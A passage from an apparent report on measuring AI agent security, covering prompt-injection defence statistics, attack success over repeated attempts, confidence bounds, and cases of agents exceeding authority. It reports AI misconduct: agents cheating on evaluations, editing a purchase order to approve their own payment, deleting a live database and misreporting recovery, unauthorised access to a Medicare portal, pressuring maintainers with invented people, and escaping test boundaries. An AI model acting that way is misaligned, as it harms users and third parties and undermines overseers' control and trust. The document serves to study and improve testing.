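To look for smaller effects, Bounite and Iklassov replaced the benchmark's tool order with a random shuffle for each case, set by a key that they drew and recorded. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed no longer changed any verdict for the seven agents. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without the sandwich defence under the same eight keys, using a test they had specified in advance. The attack success rate was lower with the defence under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average. If the defence made no difference, the chance that all eight pairs would differ in the same direction would be 2/2^8, or 0.8%. They doubled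 this to 1.6% because they were testing two agents. The defence seems to help this agent a little, which a single pair of runs could not have shown.

They also tested two other defences from the benchmark. "Instructional prevention" puts a warning around the task, and "delimiters" puts markers around it. Across 18 combinations of agent and defence, five effects passed the margin test. The table shows these five and two sandwich results that didn't pass. An attack counts as stopped if it succeeded only without the defence. The last column gives the share of stopped attacks in which the defended agent made no tool call.

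| Defence | Agent | Change in attack success rate under two seeds (points) | Margin (points) | Stopped attacks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional prevention | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 | 6.2 | 69% |
| Instructional prevention | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
| Instructional prevention | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
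| Delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | 14% |
| Sandwich (not attributed) | Qwen3-32B | −18.5, −16.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Sandwich (not attributed) | Llama-3.1-8B | −4.5, −1.8 | 25.8 | 0% |

Delimiters made one agent harder to attack and another much easier, so a company can't assume that a defence will also work on a different model. The Qwen3-32B result shows how strict the margin test is. The success rate of attacks on this model varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds, so a drop of 16 points or more is very unlikely to be noise.

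### Agents that did nothing and runs that crashed

An effect can pass the margin test without making the agent safer in any useful sense. Under instructional prevention, the share of cases in which Mistral-Nemo-12B called any tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. In many cases it wrote a plan and stopped, which the benchmark counted as a failed attack. But the defence also reduced the attack success rate from 32.8% to 11.9% among the cases in which the agent still acted. With delimiters, the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B acted fell from 80.8% to 44.2%, but when it did act, attacks succeeded about as often as before.

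An agent that does nothing also completes fewer legitimate tasks. With instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.0% of its legitimate tasks, down from 50.5%. Bounite and Iklassov therefore recommend reporting how often the agent acts and the attack success rate when it does, alongside the overall attack success rate.

Crashed runs can also make an agent look safe. Agent Security Bench records only success or failure, so an attack that never reaches the model counts as a failed attack. Two of the models couldn't accept the format of the benchmark's opening messages, and Bounite and Iklassov launched four runs by mistake without correcting it. The software rejected all 400 requests in those runs, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

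Partial failures are harder to notice. With delimiters as the defence, the software rejected 64 to 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 cases, and the benchmark reported a success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the rate was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it. That increase is within the margin, so the defence may not have caused it, but the original figures didn't show it. TARE gives failed runs a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reports how many there were.

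### Approving models and the order of evidence

Some companies have a second model approve an agent's actions, and that model's decisions can also depend on irrelevant details. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven models 98 proposed tool calls from simulated customer-service conversations. Each model received the company's policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and had to allow the call, block it or ask the user. Bounite and Iklassov then presented the evidence in different orders without changing its wording.

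When the order of the request changed, six of the seven models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the proposals, while the steadiest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating the request in the same order changed any model's decision on at most about 4% of proposals. For the three steadiest models, every change was between allowing the call and blocking it. The six less steady models allowed 71% to 86% of the proposals they hadn't allowed in the standard order when they saw them in at least one other order. This is a security problem because whoever submits the request often chooses its order.

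One remedy is to present the evidence in three random orders that the requester can't control, and to act only if all three answers agree. This cut contradictory decisions from between 3% and 47% of proposals to at most 2%. But it takes three requests instead of one, and the models disagreed with themselves on 5% to 65% of the proposals, which then had to go to a person or be refused. The study also had no correct answers to compare the decisions with, so it measured only how consistent the models were.

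### Reproducible results with the wrong explanation

A vendor that tests the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B with the first seed can truthfully report a drop of 4.5 points, and a customer who repeats the test with the same seed and server will get the same result. But the matching results don't show that the defence caused the whole drop, because neither test varied the tool order. A vendor could also try several seeds and publish only the best result, which would be just as reproducible.

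Published results may well have this problem. The original paper on Agent Security Bench reports 39 effects of these three defences, each as a single figure with no measure of variation. Of these effects, 32 are 5.0 points or smaller, and changing only the hash seed moved a success rate by 5.0 points in Bounite and Iklassov's runs. The original paper tested different models, so this comparison doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

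These findings may not all extend to other tests, because Agent Security Bench is unusually sensitive to the hash seed. In AgentDojo, the seed changes what the agent sees in only 35 of 726 cases, and it changed the verdict in 6 of those 35 for Llama-3.1-8B. It changed none of the 397 verdicts in InjecAgent, which lists its tools in a fixed order. But two copies of the server with identical settings produced different verdicts in 116 of those 397 cases, so results can depend on the machine even when the tool order is fixed.

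The study also leaves open how much the seed matters for leading commercial models. When Bounite and Iklassov tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon through a commercial service, an identical rerun changed 13.8% and 8.1% of the verdicts, respectively, so they could not isolate the seed's effect. They tried only three to six seeds for each of the seven main agents, so the effect could be larger than they measured. TARE can account only for the details that a tester thinks to list. If other software in the harness reorders something unnoticed, the tester may find out only when two supposedly identical runs disagree.

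## How many runs does a security claim about an agent need?

In January 2025, NIST reported an average success rate of 57% for single attempts at its five injection tasks. When CAISI's staff made 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. The 80% figure is closer to the risk the expenses agent faces, because an attacker can easily send 25 emails to the accounts address.

If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

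```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a billion. The formula therefore predicts a success rate of nearly 100%, but CAISI measured 80%.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Suppose the success rates for single attempts were 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%, which average 57%. Over 25 attempts at each task, an attacker would almost certainly succeed at least once on the first four and never on the fifth, so the average would be 80%. The real rates also varied widely between tasks. Applying the formula to the average rate gives too high a figure whenever the rates differ between tasks, so Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply it to each task first and then average the results.

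### Small chances and many attempts

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. Claude Opus 4.5 had this rate in the public competition of 2026, in which Dziemian and colleagues counted about 12,000 attempts against it. If participants had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, about 324 each, and every attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, but the difference also suggests that some scenarios were much easier to break than others.

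In another Gray Swan test of the same model, repeated attacks also succeeded less often than the formula predicts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

One reason is that each failure is evidence that the attack is unlikely to work, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average success rate suggests. If an attacker sends the expenses agent the same email a hundred times, little changes between attempts except the model's random sampling. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

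But an attacker can also learn from failures, which the formula doesn't account for. In the competition, successes against several models rose more steeply at certain points, possibly because participants had found a method they could reuse. Four of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios each came from a single person. The formula is therefore a useful first estimate, but it can be too high or too low.

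### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs the expenses agent n times and sees no failures. The true failure rate p could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, the tester looks for the p at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

If an agent has no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, so the agent might still fail as often as once in every hundred runs.

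If the agent reads 200 emails a day, and the test emails were typical of them, the bounds are:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Mishandled emails per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 |
| 300 | 1% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 0.05 |

The company would need 12,000 clean runs to be fairly confident of no more than one mishandled email in a month of 20 working days. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of uncertainty is zero when every run has the same result, so standard software may report a failure rate of "0% ± 0%" after only ten clean runs.

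The bound also assumes that future emails resemble the test emails, and an attacker will try to write one that doesn't. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of further attempts by the same kind of people, but no bound for a more skilful attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

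Some failures are too rare to measure by running the agent. Anthropic says that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours of its models well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Removing the expenses agent's permission to change bank details takes much less work than showing by testing that the agent misuses that permission less than once in a million runs.

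### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An attacker needs to succeed only once, while the agent's owner needs it to behave correctly every time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes between success on one try, success with retries and consistency across all tries.

Researchers who test coding agents call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pass^k, which for a single task with success rate p is:

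```
pass^k = p^k
```

If the expenses agent handles each genuine invoice correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 67% chance of handling 20 in a row correctly. Similarly, an agent that resists each independent attack 99.5% of the time has a 61% chance of resisting 100 in a row. The remaining 39% is the chance, calculated earlier, that at least one attack succeeds.

The gap between the measures can be large. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the formulas would give 88% and 0.5%. The agent evidently solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, so finding out which tasks those are could help its owner more than measuring the average more precisely.

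Testers also need to estimate pass^k correctly. Suppose the expenses agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and the owner wants to know the chance of five successes in a row. Calculating 0.8^5 gives 33%, but this is biased upwards because it uses the same runs more than once. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain only successes. Of the 252 possible groups, 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%.

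### Why repeating a test isn't the same as adding one

A tester who runs 20 hostile emails 20 times each has 400 results but has tried only 20 emails. Milletarì and Kundu show how this affects uncertainty with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, in which the average success rate was 48%. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, was 2.5 percentage points when they treated all 400 results as independent and 7.3 points when they accounted for which runs shared a task.

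A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. It extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here the careless calculation gives 43% to 53% and the correct one 34% to 63%. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error. With M tasks and N runs of each:

```
variance = (variation between tasks + variation within tasks / N) / M
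```

More runs on the same emails reduce only the second term. With unlimited runs, the tester would know exactly how the agent handles those 20 emails but would still be unsure how it would handle a new one. If the tester had run 400 different emails once each, the smaller standard error would have been correct.

How much a clean result proves depends on whether the attempts are independent. Anthropic reports that no attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios, with its strongest safeguards on and ten attempts at each scenario. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.3%. If only the scenarios are independent, the test supports a weaker claim, that attackers with ten attempts at each would break at most about 2.7% of similar scenarios. Anthropic also selected the scenarios by hand, so they aren't a random sample of what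 a browser agent will encounter.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates that repeating runs could narrow the confidence intervals on one code benchmark by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends starting with two or three runs per problem to see how much the results vary. Testers making a claim about a range of attacks should usually use the rest of their budget on new attacks.

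Repeating a run is the right choice when the claim is about one case, such as whether a particular email that reached the accounts address could have caused a payment. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) does this with coding agents, running each combination it studies 52 times on a single task. In the competition, some successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

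### Comparing two agents

A fair comparison gives both agents the same tasks, number of attempts and conditions, including harness details such as the order of the tools. The tester then calculates the difference between the agents on each task and averages these differences, so variation in task difficulty largely cancels out.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model with a further-trained version on 104 booking tasks. The original succeeded 53.4% of the time and the new version 62.7%. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, and the 9.3-point gap would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. They compared the models on the same tasks and report a standard error of 1.1 points, so the improvement on these tasks is clear.

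Small differences still take many runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that on their 500 coding tasks, a tester would need about 9 runs per task to detect an improvement of two percentage points and about 36 to detect one point. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Averaging over runs can also make security tests much more likely to detect a defence's effect. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial defence effect of three points to their data and checked how often statistical tests found it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a test on single runs found the effect in 29.5% of 2,000 simulated comparisons. A test that averaged results over six random tool orders, both with and without the defence, found it every time.

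### What developers and researchers disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the number of attempts per scenario, the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken at least once. Readers can do most of the calculations above from these figures. But the report's tables for coding and screen-operating agents have no confidence intervals, and they highlight the best scores without regard to the margin of error, as Anthropic acknowledges.

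OpenAI has disclosed less in at least one case. According to VentureBeat, the company's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, with a robustness score for known attacks on connectors. TechRepublic says the rates published for GPT-5.6 measure how often attempts succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Published intervals can also be too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on tool-using agents. The interval is so narrow that they seem to have treated tens of thousands of attempts as independent, but the attempts covered only 18 scenarios, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

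*AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks rather than attacks, repeated only its best configuration, three times, and concluded that its rankings were reproducible. Repeating one configuration can't show that the rankings would stay the same. Its "95%" intervals are also one standard deviation either side of the average. For procurement tasks, it gives a score of 83.35 ± 4.72, while the usual 95% calculation for three runs gives about ± 11.7.

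### What happens to old results after an update

After a model update, the 3/n bound from 300 clean runs of the old version no longer applies, because those runs don't sample the new version's behaviour. The new version may well be safer, but the company needs new runs to know. A better average isn't enough, because the agent can still get worse at individual tasks. In the booking example, further training raised the average by 9.3 points, but the measured success rate fell on 24 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance, since only 35 of the 86 changes in either direction were statistically significant on their own.

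The test may also change. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% and 6.5% for the same two models, but its report now covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included answers from the substitute model that handles flagged requests. A new model's September score is therefore not comparable with an old model's July score, and a company that wants to compare the two models should run both on the current test.

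Settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that thinking had been on in runs it had labelled "without thinking", because Anthropic's latest Claude models reasoned first by default. Anthropic's September report gives corrected results. Testers should set every option explicitly and check the transcripts to confirm that it took effect.

### Worst cases and averages

Worst-case figures suit security because attackers choose where to attack. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, checks for injected text reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Vendors can likewise choose favourable test conditions, so Bounite and Iklassov's margin test assumes the worst case.

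But the worst case depends on how many attempts the tester allows, and with enough attempts nearly every agent fails. The count of 40 broken scenarios also doesn't reflect that the defence stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which could give the company time to notice an attacker. Worst-case figures can also rest on very few events. When the models operated a screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1, in two scenarios, and five attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable looks safer by number of successful attempts and Opus by number of broken scenarios, but Anthropic says the difference in attack success rates is indistinguishable from noise.

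The choice of measure should probably depend on the harm. For a change to a builder's bank details, the finance team needs to know whether any email worked within a stated number of attempts, because one success could cost $60,000. For genuine invoices that the agent wrongly refers to a person, the average rate is more useful because the team can use it to estimate the extra work.

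## How can an agent exceed its authority when nobody attacks it?

An agent can misuse its permissions even when none of the emails it reads is malicious. Suppose Maria tells the expenses agent to clear all of this week's invoices by Friday, and a printing firm bills $690 for work that the purchase order prices at $650. The agent is allowed to pay only if the invoice matches the purchase order. But its drive token also lets it edit files, so the model requests a change to the purchase order and then a payment of $690. The payment goes through because the key is valid, the supplier is registered and the amount is within the limit, although the agent has in effect approved the invoice itself.

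### A goal, an obstacle and an opening

The agent in this example has a goal (clearing the invoices), meets an obstacle (the mismatch), and holds a permission that happens to let it bypass that obstacle. It also lacks a clear rule for when to stop. The company told it to pass doubtful invoices to the finance team, but Maria's deadline conflicts with that instruction, and nobody told the agent which takes priority.

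*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, traces part of the problem to training. Developers use feedback and rewards to push models towards outputs that seem helpful. According to the paper, this can teach a model to put winning ahead of the rules, including unwritten ones.

People often leave out the stopping rule because a human employee who found a task impossible would normally say so without being told to. EHO Musings, a personal newsletter, describes how OpenAI gave its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The tasks defined success clearly but offered no acceptable way to fail. OpenAI's models had never completed nearly a quarter of them, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that at least 30% were impossible by the required method. Many of the agents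 tried to cheat the scoring program instead.

### Misreading, persistence and cheating

Sometimes an agent interprets an instruction reasonably, but not as its owner intended. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess", and the model used an available chess program in all 20 runs. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, and the model didn't use the program in any of the next five runs.

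Five clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%, but even that is far below 20 out of 20, so the wording clearly mattered. The model never mentioned the chess program in its final messages, which looks suspicious, but it would have had no particular reason to mention the program if it thought using it was allowed.

Excessive persistence means continuing to pursue a goal after a refusal that the agent has understood. Anthropic cites an agent built on OpenClaw that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. A clearer description of the coding task would probably not have prevented this.

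The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach a goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, but some models evidently recognise the rule they are breaking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway.

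The edited purchase order could belong in any of these categories. The agent may have treated the $650 as a typing error, or it may have made the edit after the finance team had already refused the invoice. If its instructions forbade changing orders, it cheated. A clearer instruction could prevent a misreading but might do little to stop an agent that recognises a rule and breaks it. Removing the agent's permission to edit files would prevent the edit in every case.

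An auditor can't establish the cause just by asking the agent. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

User reports suggest that overreach is a more common complaint than cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, 6.0% as reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the job) and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. One report can have several labels. The collection rates 121 incidents, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a lost database than a misfiled email. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't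 count the runs that went well.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the application was to change without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live production database. By Lemkin's account, the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

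The agent said it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty. This fits the pattern of an agent meeting an obstacle and taking an action that happens to be available, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent kept the same access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and offer a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The separation is the stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

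### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

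OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. In September, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government was still investigating but also had no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

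The disclosure took almost three months. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, and most come from documents that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
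| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, discusses the incident at a press conference |

Some sources date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States and in universal time.

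OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, then took about four more weeks to send the email. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and called the use of a public inbox unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations concerned and was giving them technical information. Services Australia was also slow to escalate the report. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

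Replit's agent misused access it had, so a review of its permissions could have identified the danger. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent got into the portal without an account or password, so a list of its credentials would not have revealed the danger. An auditor would have had to ask which outside systems the agent could reach and what it should do if the data it wanted wasn't public.

### How often do agents cheat?

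Testers need a rule for deciding when an agent has cheated and a way to detect it. AISI had a second model read the full record of each run and label any cheating, and checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand. Every model tested attempted to cheat in some runs, and the rate of attempts didn't consistently rise or fall with capability. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

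Another method is to build shortcuts into the task so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with an existing set of coding and command-line tasks. It also tests whether warnings in the prompt keep agents from taking shortcuts that the warnings don't describe. Knowing this would help with the expenses agent, since Maria can't list every improper way to clear an invoice.

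The security company Gray Swan launched the most recent broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

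Under Gray Swan's rules, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent followed the instruction literally, but in a way no sensible employee would have.

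| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but neighbouring models may be hard to tell apart. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

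As with attack success rates, the average can hide large differences. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The expenses agent's owner should therefore look at the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes.

A low cheating rate doesn't imply good resistance to attack, so a company has to test for both. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, although they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models.

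### What autonomy adds to a test plan

The expenses agent has little reason to overreach when it is tested on fifty ordinary invoices, because the permitted steps usually work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the function that scores the result. Some tasks were chained together to approximate longer runs. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

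A test plan should therefore include long runs and tasks that get harder over time. For the expenses agent, a tester could simulate a full month of invoices, with missing purchase orders and a deadline at the end. The tester should also give the agent its real permissions, but on dummy systems. If the tester simplifies the test by removing the ability to edit purchase orders, an agent that would have edited one will pass.

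Some of the tasks should be impossible, and the agent should pass if it correctly reports that it failed. AISI discovered the value of such tasks by accident, when it misconfigured a cybersecurity task and made it unsolvable. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage, but impossible tasks need a secure test environment. A milder version for the expenses agent would be an invoice with no purchase order and a finance team that doesn't reply.

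Irreversible actions need their own tests because even a low failure rate may be too high. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and attempts to get round controls, and found these significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner also needs to know what happens after a failure, so the tester should delete the dummy database and have someone restore it from the backup, rather than rely on the agent's assessment of whether it can be restored.

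Testers can often reduce cheating by changing the environment rather than the model. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple measures to close off shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still completed as many tasks as before.

Finally, the plan should identify the points at which the agent ought to stop and ask. In OpenAI's example of the expiring subscription, that point is before the renewal. A tester can write such cases, mix them with routine ones, and count how often the agent acts when it should have asked and how often it asks when its instructions already contain the answer. An agent that asks about everything avoids the first error, but the people who have to answer may stop reading its questions.

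### Human approval and approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, could easily set in on the finance team. Suppose the expenses agent makes 20 payments a day and one in 2,000 is wrong. If Maria has to approve every payment, she will see a bad one about once in 100 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 good ones. By then, she probably won't still be comparing each invoice with its purchase order.

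People heed some security warnings, and a company can influence how many. Some of the best evidence comes from web browsers. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through 33%. Firefox saved users' exceptions and so showed fewer repeated warnings, which may explain part of the gap. The two browsers' warnings were also designed differently.

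Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval of each step with general supervision, rather than become careless. Supervision works well when someone can undo a mistake, as programmers often can, but it is a poor substitute for approval when an action may be hard to undo, such as changing a builder's bank details.

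Approval also depends on what the approver sees. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents with elements of both overreach and deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The harness should write the approval request from the values in the tool call, because an agent's own summary might describe the edited purchase order as "correcting a price". METR also found that none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident, though an alarm raised after the money has gone may be too late.

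Human approval probably works best when it is kept for a few consequential actions and fixed limits cover the rest. Maria could approve new contracts, changes to bank details and payments that differ from the purchase order, which might come to two or three requests a week. This would still miss actions that nobody thought to put on the list. The Medicare agent worked by making ordinary-looking requests to websites, and no person could have approved each one, so it needed limits on what it could reach and someone watching while it ran.

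A company can also test its approvers, for example by occasionally inserting a false request, such as a payment to the wrong account, and blocking the payment whatever Maria decides. If she approves three out of ten false requests, the company shouldn't count her approval as a reliable safeguard, and it should probably try sending her fewer requests before asking her to be more careful.

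## What happens when a security test can reach real systems?

A tester can connect the expenses agent to a dummy payment service or to the real one. The dummy puts no money at risk, but it may accept a payment that the real service would refuse, and the agent may notice that the suppliers are invented. The real service avoids both problems, but if the agent fails the test, it sends $2,000 of the company's money to a stranger.

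The risk is greater when the test measures how well an agent can hack. Evaluators switch off the filters that normally block hacking and tell the agent to break into a system. They sometimes also give it an internet connection, since a criminal would have one. If the agent strays outside the exercise, it may attack people who are not involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Other organisations then reported their own incidents.

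### AISI's test with the internet switched on

UK AISI tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In July 2026 it tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

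In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test boundary, which set the systems they were allowed to touch and the actions they were allowed to take. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to other real people, and some of the messages had harmful content.

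The activity began on 25 July, and nobody watched the evaluation itself for the next three days. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that several attempts came close and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, stopped them.

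The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so they didn't break out of its isolated machines. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

### Anthropic's tests with a connection nobody knew about

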